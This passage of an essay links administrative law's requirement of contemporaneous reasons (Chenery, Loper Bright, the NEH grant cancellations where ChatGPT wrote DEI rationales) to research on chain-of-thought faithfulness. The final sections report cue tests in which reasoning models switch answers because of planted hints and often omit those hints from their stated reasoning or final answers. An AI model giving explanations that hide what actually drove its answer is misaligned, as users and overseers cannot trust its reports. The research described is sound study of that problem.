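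People made these choices quickly and didn't care much about them, whereas a cabinet secretary would surely notice if someone reversed his order. The experiments show that a fluent, sincere reason can be false, but not how often this happens in a government office.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. They varied whether a precedent favored the defendant and whether he seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the unsympathetic defendant lost the appeal more often than the sympathetic one, by about 45 percentage points. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

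Because the study had 32 judges, the size of that effect is uncertain. The study also can't distinguish judges who hid the influence from judges who were unaware of it. Liu and Li (2019) studied the same problem in experiments with Chinese judges. Their title, *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, indicates their interest in how judges can use legal techniques to give respectable grounds for a result that bias helped produce.

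### What this means for reasons given at the time

The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's study wrote their reasons as they decided, and the shoppers explained their choices moments after making them. Neither group was trying to win a lawsuit. Requiring reasons at the time of decision excludes arguments a lawyer thinks of two years later, but those reasons can still misdescribe what drove the choice. The Chenery rule remains sound where it protects an agency's authority to choose, but this is a reason not to assume that an official's stated reason is the real one just because it was given on time.

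Having to give reasons may still improve a decision if the decider knows about the requirement beforehand. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock (1983), people read the evidence from a murder case. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict were not unduly swayed by whichever side's evidence came first. Those who found out only after reading the evidence were swayed as much as people who never had to justify their verdict.

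Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who cares how they reach their judgment. People who have already committed themselves mostly look for ways to defend what they did. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to shift their views toward it.

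Agencies meet some of these conditions. Officials know from the start that a court may review their work and will be interested in how they reasoned. But their lawyers also know which phrases judges like to see. More importantly, the law dates a decision from the day the agency issues it, and the official may have made up his mind long before. Ross started work on the citizenship question about a week into the job and signed his memo a year later. Under the Chenery rule the memo was contemporaneous, but his staff had already spent months looking for a reason to put in it.

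## Where the ban gives way: harmless errors, alternative grounds and questions of law

Critics who find remands pointless have some support in the APA, which requires courts to allow for harmless errors. Judges have long struggled to reconcile this requirement with the Chenery rule. Since 2024 they have also begun to doubt whether the rule applies when an agency's reasons concern what a statute means.

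### Harmless error

The APA's section on judicial review ends with the words "due account shall be taken of the rule of prejudicial error." An error is prejudicial if it hurt the party complaining about it, usually by affecting the outcome. Any other error is harmless, and in an ordinary civil case it is not a reason to overturn a judgment.

Congress wrote this clause in 1946, three years after the first Chenery decision, and did not explain how the two fit together. To decide whether an error was harmless, a court has to predict what the agency would have done without it. That can come very close to making the agency's decision for it, which Chenery forbids.

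For decades the Supreme Court discussed the *Chenery* rule and the harmless-error rule without mentioning them together. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), it held that the APA calls for the same kind of harmless-error rule that courts apply in civil cases, and it did not cite *Chenery*. In *Calcutt*, the case of the Michigan banker, it insisted on a remand and ignored the harmless-error clause. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, pointed out both omissions on the blog Notice & Comment.

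In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the Court finally acknowledged the conflict. Under a 2009 statute, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a tobacco product that was not on the market before February 15, 2007. The FDA must refuse unless the company shows that the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health." The agency must consider both smokers who might quit cigarettes and people who might start using tobacco.

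The FDA applied this requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016, and in 2021 it turned down more than a million applications for flavored ones. The applicants included companies that sold dessert, candy and fruit flavors. The FDA said they had no randomized trial, no study that followed users over time, and no other robust evidence that these flavors had benefits over tobacco flavor.

The companies complained that the FDA had changed its standards after telling them what to submit. The Fifth Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of the complaint. Justice Alito applied the usual test for a change of position, under which a court first decides whether the agency changed an existing policy.

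The Court found the FDA's decisions consistent enough with its earlier guidance. The FDA had never explicitly said that companies must compare fruit flavors with tobacco flavor. But it had asked for comparisons between products and warned about flavors that attract the young, and the companies' own applications had attempted such comparisons. An internal memo from July 2021 was harder for the FDA to explain, because it called the lack of a trial or long-term study a "fatal flaw." The FDA said it had replaced the memo and had not relied on it, and the Court accepted this under the presumption of regularity.

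The FDA had said the companies' marketing plans would be "critical," but it did not evaluate them, "for the sake of efficiency." It did not defend this omission. It argued that the error was harmless because it had since reviewed nearly identical plans from other manufacturers and refused their applications too.

The Fifth Circuit had rejected that argument because it read Calcutt to excuse an error only when the law required the agency to reach the same result. The Supreme Court thought this reading went too far. It cited a 1964 case for the principle that a remand is pointless when the error clearly "had no bearing" on the agency's procedure or the substance of its decision. For instance, an agency may have supported its decision with many factual findings, only one of which is wrong.

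But the Court also doubted the FDA's position that the challenger must prove the error had a "substantial bearing" on the decision. It preferred Judge Henry Friendly's formulation, under which a court should generally remand even if it sees a strong possibility that the agency would reach the same result by other reasoning.

These approaches differ mainly in who benefits from doubt. Suppose a judge thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the FDA would still have refused the companies if it had read their plans. Under Friendly's approach, the judge would normally send the case back. Under the FDA's approach, the companies would probably lose, because they could not show that the plans would have mattered.

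The Court did not settle the standard and left the Fifth Circuit to reconsider the question with little additional guidance (*Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions*, The Regulatory Review, 2025). But it remarked that the FDA had not identified any case in which the Court excused a legal error because of what the agency decided later.

Such evidence should be treated warily, because once the FDA had refused these companies without reading their plans, approving a competitor because of a similar plan would have been embarrassing. The FDA had better evidence from the time of the original refusals, when it wrote that, in its experience, marketing restrictions could not make up for an otherwise inadequate application for a flavored product. That suggests it would have refused even if it had read the plans, though it leaves unclear why the FDA had told companies the plans were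 critical.

### When one of several reasons fails

Agencies often give more than one reason for a decision. If one of them fails, a court may still uphold the decision, provided the remaining reasons are good enough to support it and it is clear that the agency would have decided the same way without the bad one. This rule is consistent with the ban on late reasons, because the agency stated every ground when it decided.

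Suppose the original letter refusing the dock had cited both mussels and barges as reasons. The agency's survey still shows no mussels, so the first reason fails, but the danger to barges is real.

In one version, the agency writes in its letter that it never allows private docks in the shipping channel, that this dock would be in the channel, and that the mussels are a further reason to refuse. Its files show that it has turned down every such application for twenty years. The agency would plainly have refused this one even without the reason about mussels, so the court can uphold the decision.

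In the other version, the agency writes in its letter that barges could probably get around the dock if the owner put lights on it, and that it often grants permits on that condition. It refuses this one because the dock would also destroy the mussels. A reasonable agency could still refuse the permit because of the barges alone. But this agency might well have granted it if not for the mussels, so the court should send the case back.

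The test is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different. A court can't rerun the decision without the mussels, so it has to infer the result from the letter and the agency's past practice.

An agency can make that inference easier by stating that each of its reasons is sufficient alone, as Secretary Nielsen did in her memo on DACA. Such a statement is useful evidence, but any lawyer can add one, so it deserves more weight when the agency's record supports it, as the twenty years of refusals did in the first version.

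The test also works oddly when the stated reasons are not the real ones. The official with forty applications to clear would have refused the dock even without citing the mussels or the barges, because she had already decided to refuse it. The less her stated reasons influenced her, the more certain we can be that she would have made the same decision without one of them.

### Why reading a statute may be different

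The dock and e-cigarette decisions were choices Congress had left to an agency. Agencies also have to interpret statutes, and for forty years courts treated many of those interpretations as choices left to the agency too.

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), if a statute was silent or ambiguous on a question, a court had to accept any permissible reading the agency adopted, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. *Chevron's Legacy* (2025), an essay in the Harvard Law Review Forum, explains that courts came to treat this silence or ambiguity as an implicit delegation of power to the agency.

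The purpose of the Chenery rule in this system was to keep judges from taking over the agency's job of choosing among a statute's permissible readings. The agency could switch from one permissible reading to another, but it had to explain why.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that courts must use their own judgment to find the single best reading of a statute. A good explanation therefore can't save an agency's reading if another is better, and it is hard to see why a poor explanation should matter if the agency's reading is the best one.

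An agency's view can still help a court find the best reading. The Supreme Court noted that judges had long given particular respect to readings the executive branch adopted at about the time Congress passed the statute. Courts may also give an agency's reading weight based on how well reasoned it is, which lawyers call Skidmore weight. But if an agency's argument about the meaning of a word persuades a judge, the same argument can also persuade the judge in a lawyer's brief.

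Suppose the official refuses the dock because she believes the river statute bans all private docks, and she cites a section that Congress has repealed. In court, the government's lawyer argues that another section contains the ban.

If he is right, the agency had to refuse the permit, and a remand would only correct the citation. But if the other section leaves the choice to the agency, the court can't uphold the decision on that ground. The official thought she had to refuse, so she never considered whether to allow this dock, and the court can't assume that she would have refused it.

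The 1943 Chenery opinion already contained this division, since Justice Frankfurter interpreted the precedents himself and declined only to supply the missing policy judgment.

### EDF v. EPA

On July 28, 2026, in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the D.C. Circuit came close to ruling on whether *Chenery* still covers statutory interpretation. The case concerned the permits that large factories and power plants need under the Clean Air Act before making a change that increases their emissions.

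The EPA uses two steps to decide whether a plant needs a permit. It first asks whether the project itself would increase emissions significantly. If so, it asks whether reductions elsewhere at the plant would cancel out the increase. The EPA used to count only a project's increases at the first step, but in a 2018 memo and a 2020 rule it began to subtract the project's reductions.

Suppose a project adds 60 tons of a pollutant in one part of a plant and removes 25 tons in another, and an increase of 40 tons or more is significant. Under the old method, the first step counted only the 60 tons added, so the plant had to go on to the second step. The new method also subtracts the 25 tons removed, which leaves 35, so the plant needs no permit. Environmental groups objected that companies could bundle unrelated changes into one project, and that the first step lacked the second step's limits on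 which reductions count.

They argued that the EPA had based the rule on its power under *Chevron* to fill gaps in an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright* had since removed that ground, they said, and *Chenery* barred the court from upholding the rule on the different ground that it matched the best reading of the Act. If this argument had succeeded, it could have threatened other *Chevron*-era rules even where the agency had read the statute correctly.

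Judge Karen Henderson, writing for the court, replied that Chenery's application was "far from certain." She saw reason to think that Chenery no longer applies to a pure question of statutory interpretation. In footnote 11, she raised a second doubt based on the Clean Air Act's own harmless-error clause, which lets a court invalidate a rule for procedural errors only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that the rule would have been significantly different without them. This clause seems to excuse more errors than the APA's, and the court thought it might also relax the Chenery rule.

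The court left both questions open and relied on the alternative-grounds test. When the EPA issued the rule in 2020, it also said that the rule was consistent with "the best reading of" the Act. The court therefore asked whether the EPA would have issued the rule on that ground alone, and found that it clearly would have.

The court explained why in footnote 12. The EPA had consistently said that its approach was both the best reading of the Act and sound policy. The court thought it unlikely that the EPA would have given up such a rule merely because judges would not defer to its reading. Chevron's future was already in doubt by the time of the 2018 memo.

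This is probably right, although the EPA's history is less consistent than the footnote suggests. The EPA proposed the same approach in 2006, called it sound policy, and shelved it in 2009 for further consideration. Still, what different officials did in 2009 is weak evidence about those who wrote the 2020 rule.

It is stranger that the ruling depended so much on the words "best reading." The EPA gave up almost nothing in 2020 by claiming that its reading was the best one as well as a permissible one. If it had left that claim out, the court would have had to decide whether Chenery applied, even though the statute and the rule would have been the same.

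The court then decided for itself that the rule, on its face, was consistent with the Act. It also examined the EPA's explanation for declining to add recordkeeping requirements and found it adequate. In another footnote, it noted, quoting an earlier case, that an action can be consistent with a statute and still be arbitrary. The EPA had run the first step differently for decades, and the court did not say that the old method was illegal. Even if Chenery does not apply to the EPA's reading of the Act, there is a good argument that it applies to the EPA's choice between two lawful methods.

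### What other courts have said

Henderson cited several decisions for her first doubt, including *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, which the D.C. Circuit (2026) had issued in February. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had agreed to give taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement for use in criminal investigations. Immigrant groups argued that the tax code prohibited this and that the IRS had changed its interpretation without explanation.

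The court held that the code plainly authorized the disclosures. It said that once a court has determined what a statute means, "there is no reason to seek an agency's explanation" for changing its view. In the court's view, *Loper Bright* had "upended" the foundation for such challenges, at least where the statute gives the agency no discretion.

That language is strong, but the court had other reasons to reject the claim. The groups had conceded that a remand would be a "useless formality" if they lost on the meaning of the code, and the court held that the agreement was not a final action it could review. The case was also still at a preliminary stage. The court read the code as requiring the IRS to disclose an address when it receives a valid request, so a remand might have been unnecessary even under Calcutt. Notice & Comment's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores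 (D.C. Cir.)* argues that the decision leaves the general duty to explain changes of position intact.

Henderson also cited a concurrence in the Ninth Circuit's *Jose Alcocer-Vargas v. Pamela Bondi* (2025). The government wanted to deport a Mexican citizen because of an Arizona conviction for possessing drug paraphernalia. He argued that Arizona's law covered chemical variants of methamphetamine that federal law might not, and the Board of Immigration Appeals had not addressed this argument. The government itself asked the court to send the case back because it believed Chenery required it, and the court agreed to do so.

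Judge Campbell Barker agreed to the remand only because the government had asked for it. He thought the court could itself decide whether a conviction involving one of these variants was a crime "relating to" a federally controlled drug. In his view, *Chenery* protects an agency's findings of fact, policy judgments and discretion, but not legal interpretations that courts review without deference. He cited appeals court decisions from 2011, 2015 and 2017. The idea is therefore older than *Loper Bright*, but it matters more after that decision because courts now decide more questions without deference.

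Two trial judges have also raised the issue. In *Matson Navigation Company, Inc. v. Department of Transportation*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a shipping company challenged orders that let a competitor's ships into a subsidized fleet. *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), a commentary by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, quotes a footnote in which Judge Randolph Moss observed that the Supreme Court "has not yet addressed" whether *Chenery* still applies to statutory interpretation. He added that a court must consider whether *Loper Bright* leaves the agency anything to do on remand.

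Moss rejected one of Matson's Chenery arguments without having to settle the matter. The agency had not repeated a certain distinction in the challenged orders, but it had explained it at length in an earlier memo about the same program, so it plainly had not invented the distinction for the lawsuit.

Judge John Cronan went further in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. MoneyLion Technologies*. According to the foundation, he held that after *Loper Bright*, *Chenery* "does not limit what interpretive arguments the Court may consider" when it determines what a statute means. The Bureau was suing a company under a law that protects members of the military from predatory lenders, so the case was not an ordinary challenge to an agency's order.

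These opinions all lean the same way, but none of them binds the whole country, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

### Discretion and the best reading

If these judges are right, the importance of an agency's stated reasons depends on the kind of question it was answering. When Congress has left the agency a choice, the decision is valid only if the agency's stated reasons support it, and a court can't supply better ones. But if the statute has one right reading, the agency's reasons are only arguments, and a court may find them persuasive or uphold the agency's reading for a reason the agency never considered.

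A similar distinction applies to instructions. Suppose a user tells a language model to delete "the old reports," and the context shows she means the ones with newer versions. A model that deletes those files has read the instruction correctly even if its explanation is nonsense, and a good explanation would not excuse deleting other files. But if she tells it to delete whatever it thinks the company no longer needs, she leaves the choice to the model. There may be several acceptable choices, and she needs its reasons to judge whether it chose sensibly.

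*Loper Bright* recognizes that some statutes give an agency discretion, and courts must still check that the agency reasoned properly in using it. *Chevron's Legacy* adds that a statute may delegate discretion implicitly, so courts will still have to decide whether a question is one of law or of agency discretion.

Sometimes this is easy. An immigration regulation lets the Board of Immigration Appeals accept a late brief "in its discretion." When the Board refused one, the Ninth Circuit (2026), citing Chenery, judged the refusal by the Board's own explanation and found an abuse of discretion.

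Tax credits for clean energy are a harder case. To qualify, a developer may have to begin construction by a certain date. The IRS had let developers show that they had begun either by starting physical work or by meeting the "Five Percent Test," which was based on their spending. In 2025 it dropped the Five Percent Test. Federal Tax Procedure's *DC District Court Vacates IRS Notice* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Washington threw out the change because the IRS had not adequately explained it.

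This can be reconciled with *Centro*, even though the IRS had changed its position on what it means to "begin construction." The 5 percent figure can't be derived from those two words, so someone had to choose it, and deciding whether to keep it is much more like setting policy than finding the best reading of a statute.

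## A case in which ChatGPT wrote the reasons: the humanities grants of 2025

The award of a humanities grant is among the most discretionary federal decisions. Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to support research, archives, exhibitions and teaching, and gave its chairperson the final decision on each grant. Outside experts, the staff and a council of private citizens normally review applications before the chairperson decides. If the NEH cancels a grant, a court applying the Chenery rule would look for the chairperson's reasons.

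In early April 2025, more than 1,400 grantees received letters canceling grants worth over $100 million in total. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several individual grantees sued in *American Council of Learned Societies v. NEH*, and the lawsuit revealed that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons used to choose which grants to cancel. On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) of the federal trial court in Manhattan ruled for the grantees in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

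### How DOGE chose the grants

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a label for efforts to include people who have historically faced exclusion or discrimination. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office and rated each one's connection to DEI and a few related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

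On March 12, the NEH's leaders met with Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the Executive Office of the President. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or awarded grants before.

Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short descriptions from the staff's spreadsheet and asked of each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in less than 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and then giving a brief explanation. He didn't define DEI, and he later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

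One grant was for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered yes, summarized the description in a sentence that ran well over the limit, and added "#DEI." Another project used special imaging to recover damaged copies of ancient writings attributed to Moses but left out of the Hebrew Bible. ChatGPT classified this as DEI because of its connection to Jewish thought. A third would have digitized flap books, which have parts the reader can lift, from a medical history library in Minnesota. ChatGPT said this would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts."

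Fox copied the explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the list to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. McDonald did not know ChatGPT had written them. He testified that he didn't think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel. When the grantees' lawyers showed him the rationale for the flap books, he said it "mischaracterizes the grant." He also saw no DEI in a project to digitize African-American newspapers from California, which ChatGPT had flagged for preserving "underrepresented voices."

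Before the letters went out, McDonald had noticed that some rationales were weak. On April 1 he emailed Fox that a grant should continue if its rationale showed no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision," and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from outside the NEH's email system.

In one version of the letter, DOGE told grantees that their grants no longer served the NEH's priorities, that they had failed to comply with the terms, and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. DOGE did not mention DEI, so a historian of plastics who received this version could not have guessed that anyone had connected the project with DEI.

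### What the court decided

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

- **Authority.** Congress had given DOGE no power to cancel NEH grants, and the undisputed evidence showed that DOGE, not McDonald, had canceled these.
- **The First Amendment.** DOGE had penalized grantees for viewpoints it associated with DEI, and for their perceived association with the Biden administration.
- **Equal protection.** DOGE had used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose grants for cancellation, which violated the Fifth Amendment.

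The plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious under the APA. In 2025 the Supreme Court had issued two emergency orders suggesting that APA challenges to canceled grants may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. The Authors Guild conceded that these orders appeared to rule out its APA claims in McMahon's court. McMahon could give the plaintiffs the same relief on their other claims, so she left the APA question for later.

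The ruling is not a precedent on whether reasons written by ChatGPT can pass the State Farm test, because the plaintiffs had not asked for judgment under the APA in their motions. This is easy to miss in accounts of the case. The American Historical Association (2026), one of the plaintiffs, announced that McMahon had granted summary judgment "on all counts."

The ban on late reasons did matter earlier in the case. The government first produced an administrative record of 27 documents, none of which showed how anyone had chosen which grants to cancel. In December 2025 McMahon held that she couldn't review the cancellations on that record, because it left out the contemporaneous reasons for them. She ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to collect evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and the use of ChatGPT became known.

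### The government's defense

The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the President's orders and the priorities of a new administration. It quoted Justice Rehnquist's remark in State Farm about elections, but McMahon pointed out that the government had omitted his condition that the agency stay within the bounds Congress set. Congress had told the NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures and to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. DOGE had treated those subjects as grounds for cancellation.

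The government also said that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument." DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She compared this defense to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for fake citations in a brief. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step," but neither he nor the government's lawyers could point to one grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

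She was surely right. If the defense worked, officials could avoid responsibility for a classification by having a model make it and not checking the result. The defense would also be a strange one for an agency to raise under the Chenery rule, because the agency would be denying that its reasons were its own.

McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. She ordered it to withdraw the letters but did not require it to pay the grantees immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that it was unclear on the day of the ruling whether the government would appeal.

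### Who gave the reasons, and were they good enough?

ChatGPT's rationales were not post hoc, since Fox had them before he sent the letters. But McDonald, the person Congress had put in charge, didn't write them, and he objected to some. He later testified that he "was the final decider," but McMahon did not believe him, and he couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and canceled others.

The letters are misleading on this question. They had the acting chairman's name at the bottom, and grantees received them when the cancellations took effect. A judge who saw only the letters would probably have concluded that the right official had given his reasons on time.

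Neither set of reasons was adequate. In the letter, DOGE accused each grantee of materially failing to comply with the grant's terms, but nobody had checked whether any of them had. Some of ChatGPT's rationales were absurd, and others described the project fairly. For instance, it flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans during Reconstruction, because the massacre had significantly affected Black civil rights. The description is accurate, but it is a bad reason to cancel the grant, because Congress had told the NEH to support work on minority cultures. Under the State Farm test, canceling the grant for that reason would probably count as relying on a factor Congress did not intend the agency to consider. A more accurate model would therefore not have solved the problem.

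### Did the rationales drive the cancellations?

Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep, so a yes from ChatGPT was enough to get a grant canceled. McMahon found that DOGE had canceled 1,057 grants on the basis of the DEI label "and that basis alone."

That is hard to reconcile with what happened to the other grants. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists, and roughly 420 of them did not have the label. It spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years. On these figures, around nine in ten of the unlabeled grants were canceled anyway. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate," as far as possible.

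So the label probably made no difference to many of the labeled grants. The figures are approximate, and the unlabeled grants may have differed in other ways that mattered to DOGE, so we can't say how many labeled grants would have survived without the label. This does not weaken McMahon's ruling much, because she held that canceling grants for their association with Biden was also unconstitutional. But a grantee who had persuaded Fox that plastics have nothing to do with DEI would probably have lost the grant anyway.

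A separate question is whether ChatGPT's explanations accurately described what had produced its answers. Fox's prompt made ChatGPT put the verdict first, so it wrote each explanation after it had already answered yes or no. The explanation could still be accurate, but the order gives us no reason to think that the explanation led to the verdict.

McMahon compared ChatGPT's answers about two projects for veterans. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a series of discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and no for a program in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read literature about war. The reason it gave for the no was that the Texas project "focuses on veterans," which was also true of the other project. McMahon concluded that ethnicity made the difference. It probably did, and ChatGPT's rationale had mentioned Chinese American veterans. But the descriptions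 also differed in other ways, and a proper test would change only the veterans' ethnicity.

She also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to satisfy him. The record contains no test of this conjecture. ChatGPT sometimes answered no, and it may not have seen the earlier requests if Fox entered each description in a separate conversation.

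A simpler explanation is the wording of the prompt. Almost any humanities project relates "at all" to a term as broad as DEI, especially if nobody defines it. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum's plan to display a whale skeleton because the description included the museum's promise of an "inclusive" experience for visitors. One could compare the two explanations by running the same descriptions again, each in a new conversation, and asking whether DEI is the project's main subject. If most of the strange answers disappeared, the original wording would be the more likely cause.

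### Rules that an agency drafts with AI

An agency could also use a model to draft a new rule and its explanation. The Chenery rule would not forbid this, just as it does not forbid staff from drafting explanations. A secretary who reads a model's draft, agrees with it and signs it before issuing the rule has given contemporaneous reasons. The NEH case was different because DOGE had taken the decision away from the agency's head.

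The State Farm test could become less informative, though. Suppose an agency receives 9,000 comments on a proposed rule, and a model drafts a sensible reply to each in an afternoon. A court would normally take a sensible reply as a sign that the agency considered the comment, but nobody at the agency may have read either one. Similarly, if a model had supplied the discussion of airbags that was missing in State Farm, the courts would have lost a useful sign that NHTSA had not thought about airbags.

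A challenger who suspected this would want to see the prompts. McMahon's order about the record would help, because she treated the missing material about generative AI as something the government should have produced. But a prompt asking for the best arguments for a rule the secretary had already chosen would not prove pretext by itself, since Chief Justice Roberts saw nothing improper in lawyers doing similar work in the census case.

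## Reasons a model writes before it answers

In the NEH case, the prompt made ChatGPT give its verdict first and its explanation second. Developers train many newer models, called reasoning models, to write a chain of thought first, often thousands of words long, while the answer can still change.

The chain of thought may well determine the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including the reasoning so far. But that text also includes the user's request, so the model can get its answer directly from the request without using its reasoning. We can't tell which happened by reading the chain because, as *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out, a chain whose steps fit together may be real step-by-step reasoning or an explanation of an answer the model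 reached some other way.

Researchers therefore change something and see what happens to the answer. They may add a detail to the request, cut or alter the reasoning, or change what they find inside the model.

### The cue test

Suppose a company gives a model access to its files and tells it to "clean up the old reports." The instruction could mean moving them to an archive or deleting them. We want to know whether a particular detail affects how the model interprets the instruction, and whether the model mentions that detail in its reasons. The numbers below are invented.

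1. We run the instruction 200 times. The model deletes the reports in 40 runs and archives them in the other 160.
2. We add a cue, a note in the folder in which a former employee mentions that he always deleted his. We run the instruction 200 more times, and the model deletes the reports in 130 runs.
3. We read the chains of thought from those 130 runs. Only 26 mention the note.

Without the note, we would expect about 40 deletions in the second batch too, so the note changed the reading in about 90 runs. We don't know which of the 130 these were, but even if all 26 chains that mention the note came from these runs, the other 64 left it out. So the model omitted the note from its reasons in at least 71 percent of the runs where the note changed its reading.

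In general, let p₀ be the share of runs without the cue that end in deletion, and p₁ the share with it. Let m be the share of all runs with the cue in which the model both deletes the reports and mentions the cue. Then:

Minimum share of changed readings that omit the cue = 1 − m / (p₁ − p₀)

Here that is 1 − 0.13/0.45, or 0.71. If m is bigger than p₁ − p₀, the result is negative and the test can't establish any omissions.

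The figure of 90 assumes that the note only pushes the model toward deletion. If the note also prevented deletion in some runs, it must have caused more than 90 deletions, and the share of omissions would be higher. The two batches must also be alike except for the note, and large enough to limit the effect of chance. With 200 runs in each, the true number of changed readings could be anywhere from about 73 to 107, which would put the minimum share of omissions between 64 and 76 percent. Finally, we have to be able to recognize a mention, which is difficult.

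Leaving out the cue doesn't always make the stated reason false. The note might have led the model to check whether the reports were duplicates, and the model might then have deleted them because they were, and said so. This resembles Newell and Shanks's objection to the stocking experiment. The reason would be true but incomplete, and someone who relied on it wouldn't know that removing the note would have prevented the deletion.

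### What cue tests have found

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they added hints, such as a suggested answer, to prompts, and that the hints changed the models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long explanation is not a sign that the model has disclosed the hint. These rates may still be better than those of older models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than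 models without reasoning training.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. He used 498 multiple-choice questions from the standard collections MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. He told the model in one hint that a Stanford professor favored that answer, in another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and in a third that someone had taken it from the answer key without authorization.

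Young found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, excluding a hint that only reordered the options. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. The rate was 79.4 percent when the hint was a stolen answer key and 35.5 percent when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer.

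### What counts as a mention

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice the 39 percent that Chen and colleagues reported for a model of the same name. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies, and that the studies used different standards for what counted as acknowledging a hint.

The scoring standard alone can change the result substantially. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scores the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in 74.4 percent. Adding a panel of AI judges for the cases the search missed raised the figure to 82.6 percent. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, produced a figure of only 69.7 percent, because it assessed whether the chain of thought relied on the hint.

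The professor hint shows why, because a model can mention the professor without admitting that it followed him. It might write, "The professor thinks it's C, but let me work it out," and then argue its way to C. The keyword search and panel together counted 97.3 percent of the professor cases as acknowledged, the highest rate for any hint. Sonnet counted 53.9 percent, the second-lowest rate, above only the supposed earlier answer. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Ohio v. EPA* when it refused to treat the agency's awareness of a problem as an explanation.

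An acknowledgment rate therefore means little unless we know how the researchers scored it. But even by the most generous method, models failed to acknowledge about one in six of the hints that changed their answers.

Where a model mentions the hint also matters, because many products show users only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4 percent of 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted wrong answer, such words appeared only in the chain of thought. In 32.4 percent they appeared in both places, and in 11.8 percent in neither. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93 percent of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 final answers.

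These figures are rough. The keywords included "expert," "pattern" and "source," which can appear in reasoning about an exam question for other reasons, especially when the chain is long. A short answer also leaves out most of the reasoning, so an omission there isn't necessarily concealment. Still, a user who sees only the answer has the same problem as a judge who saw only the NEH's cancellation letters and not the spreadsheet behind them.

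### Inconsistent reasons without a planted hint

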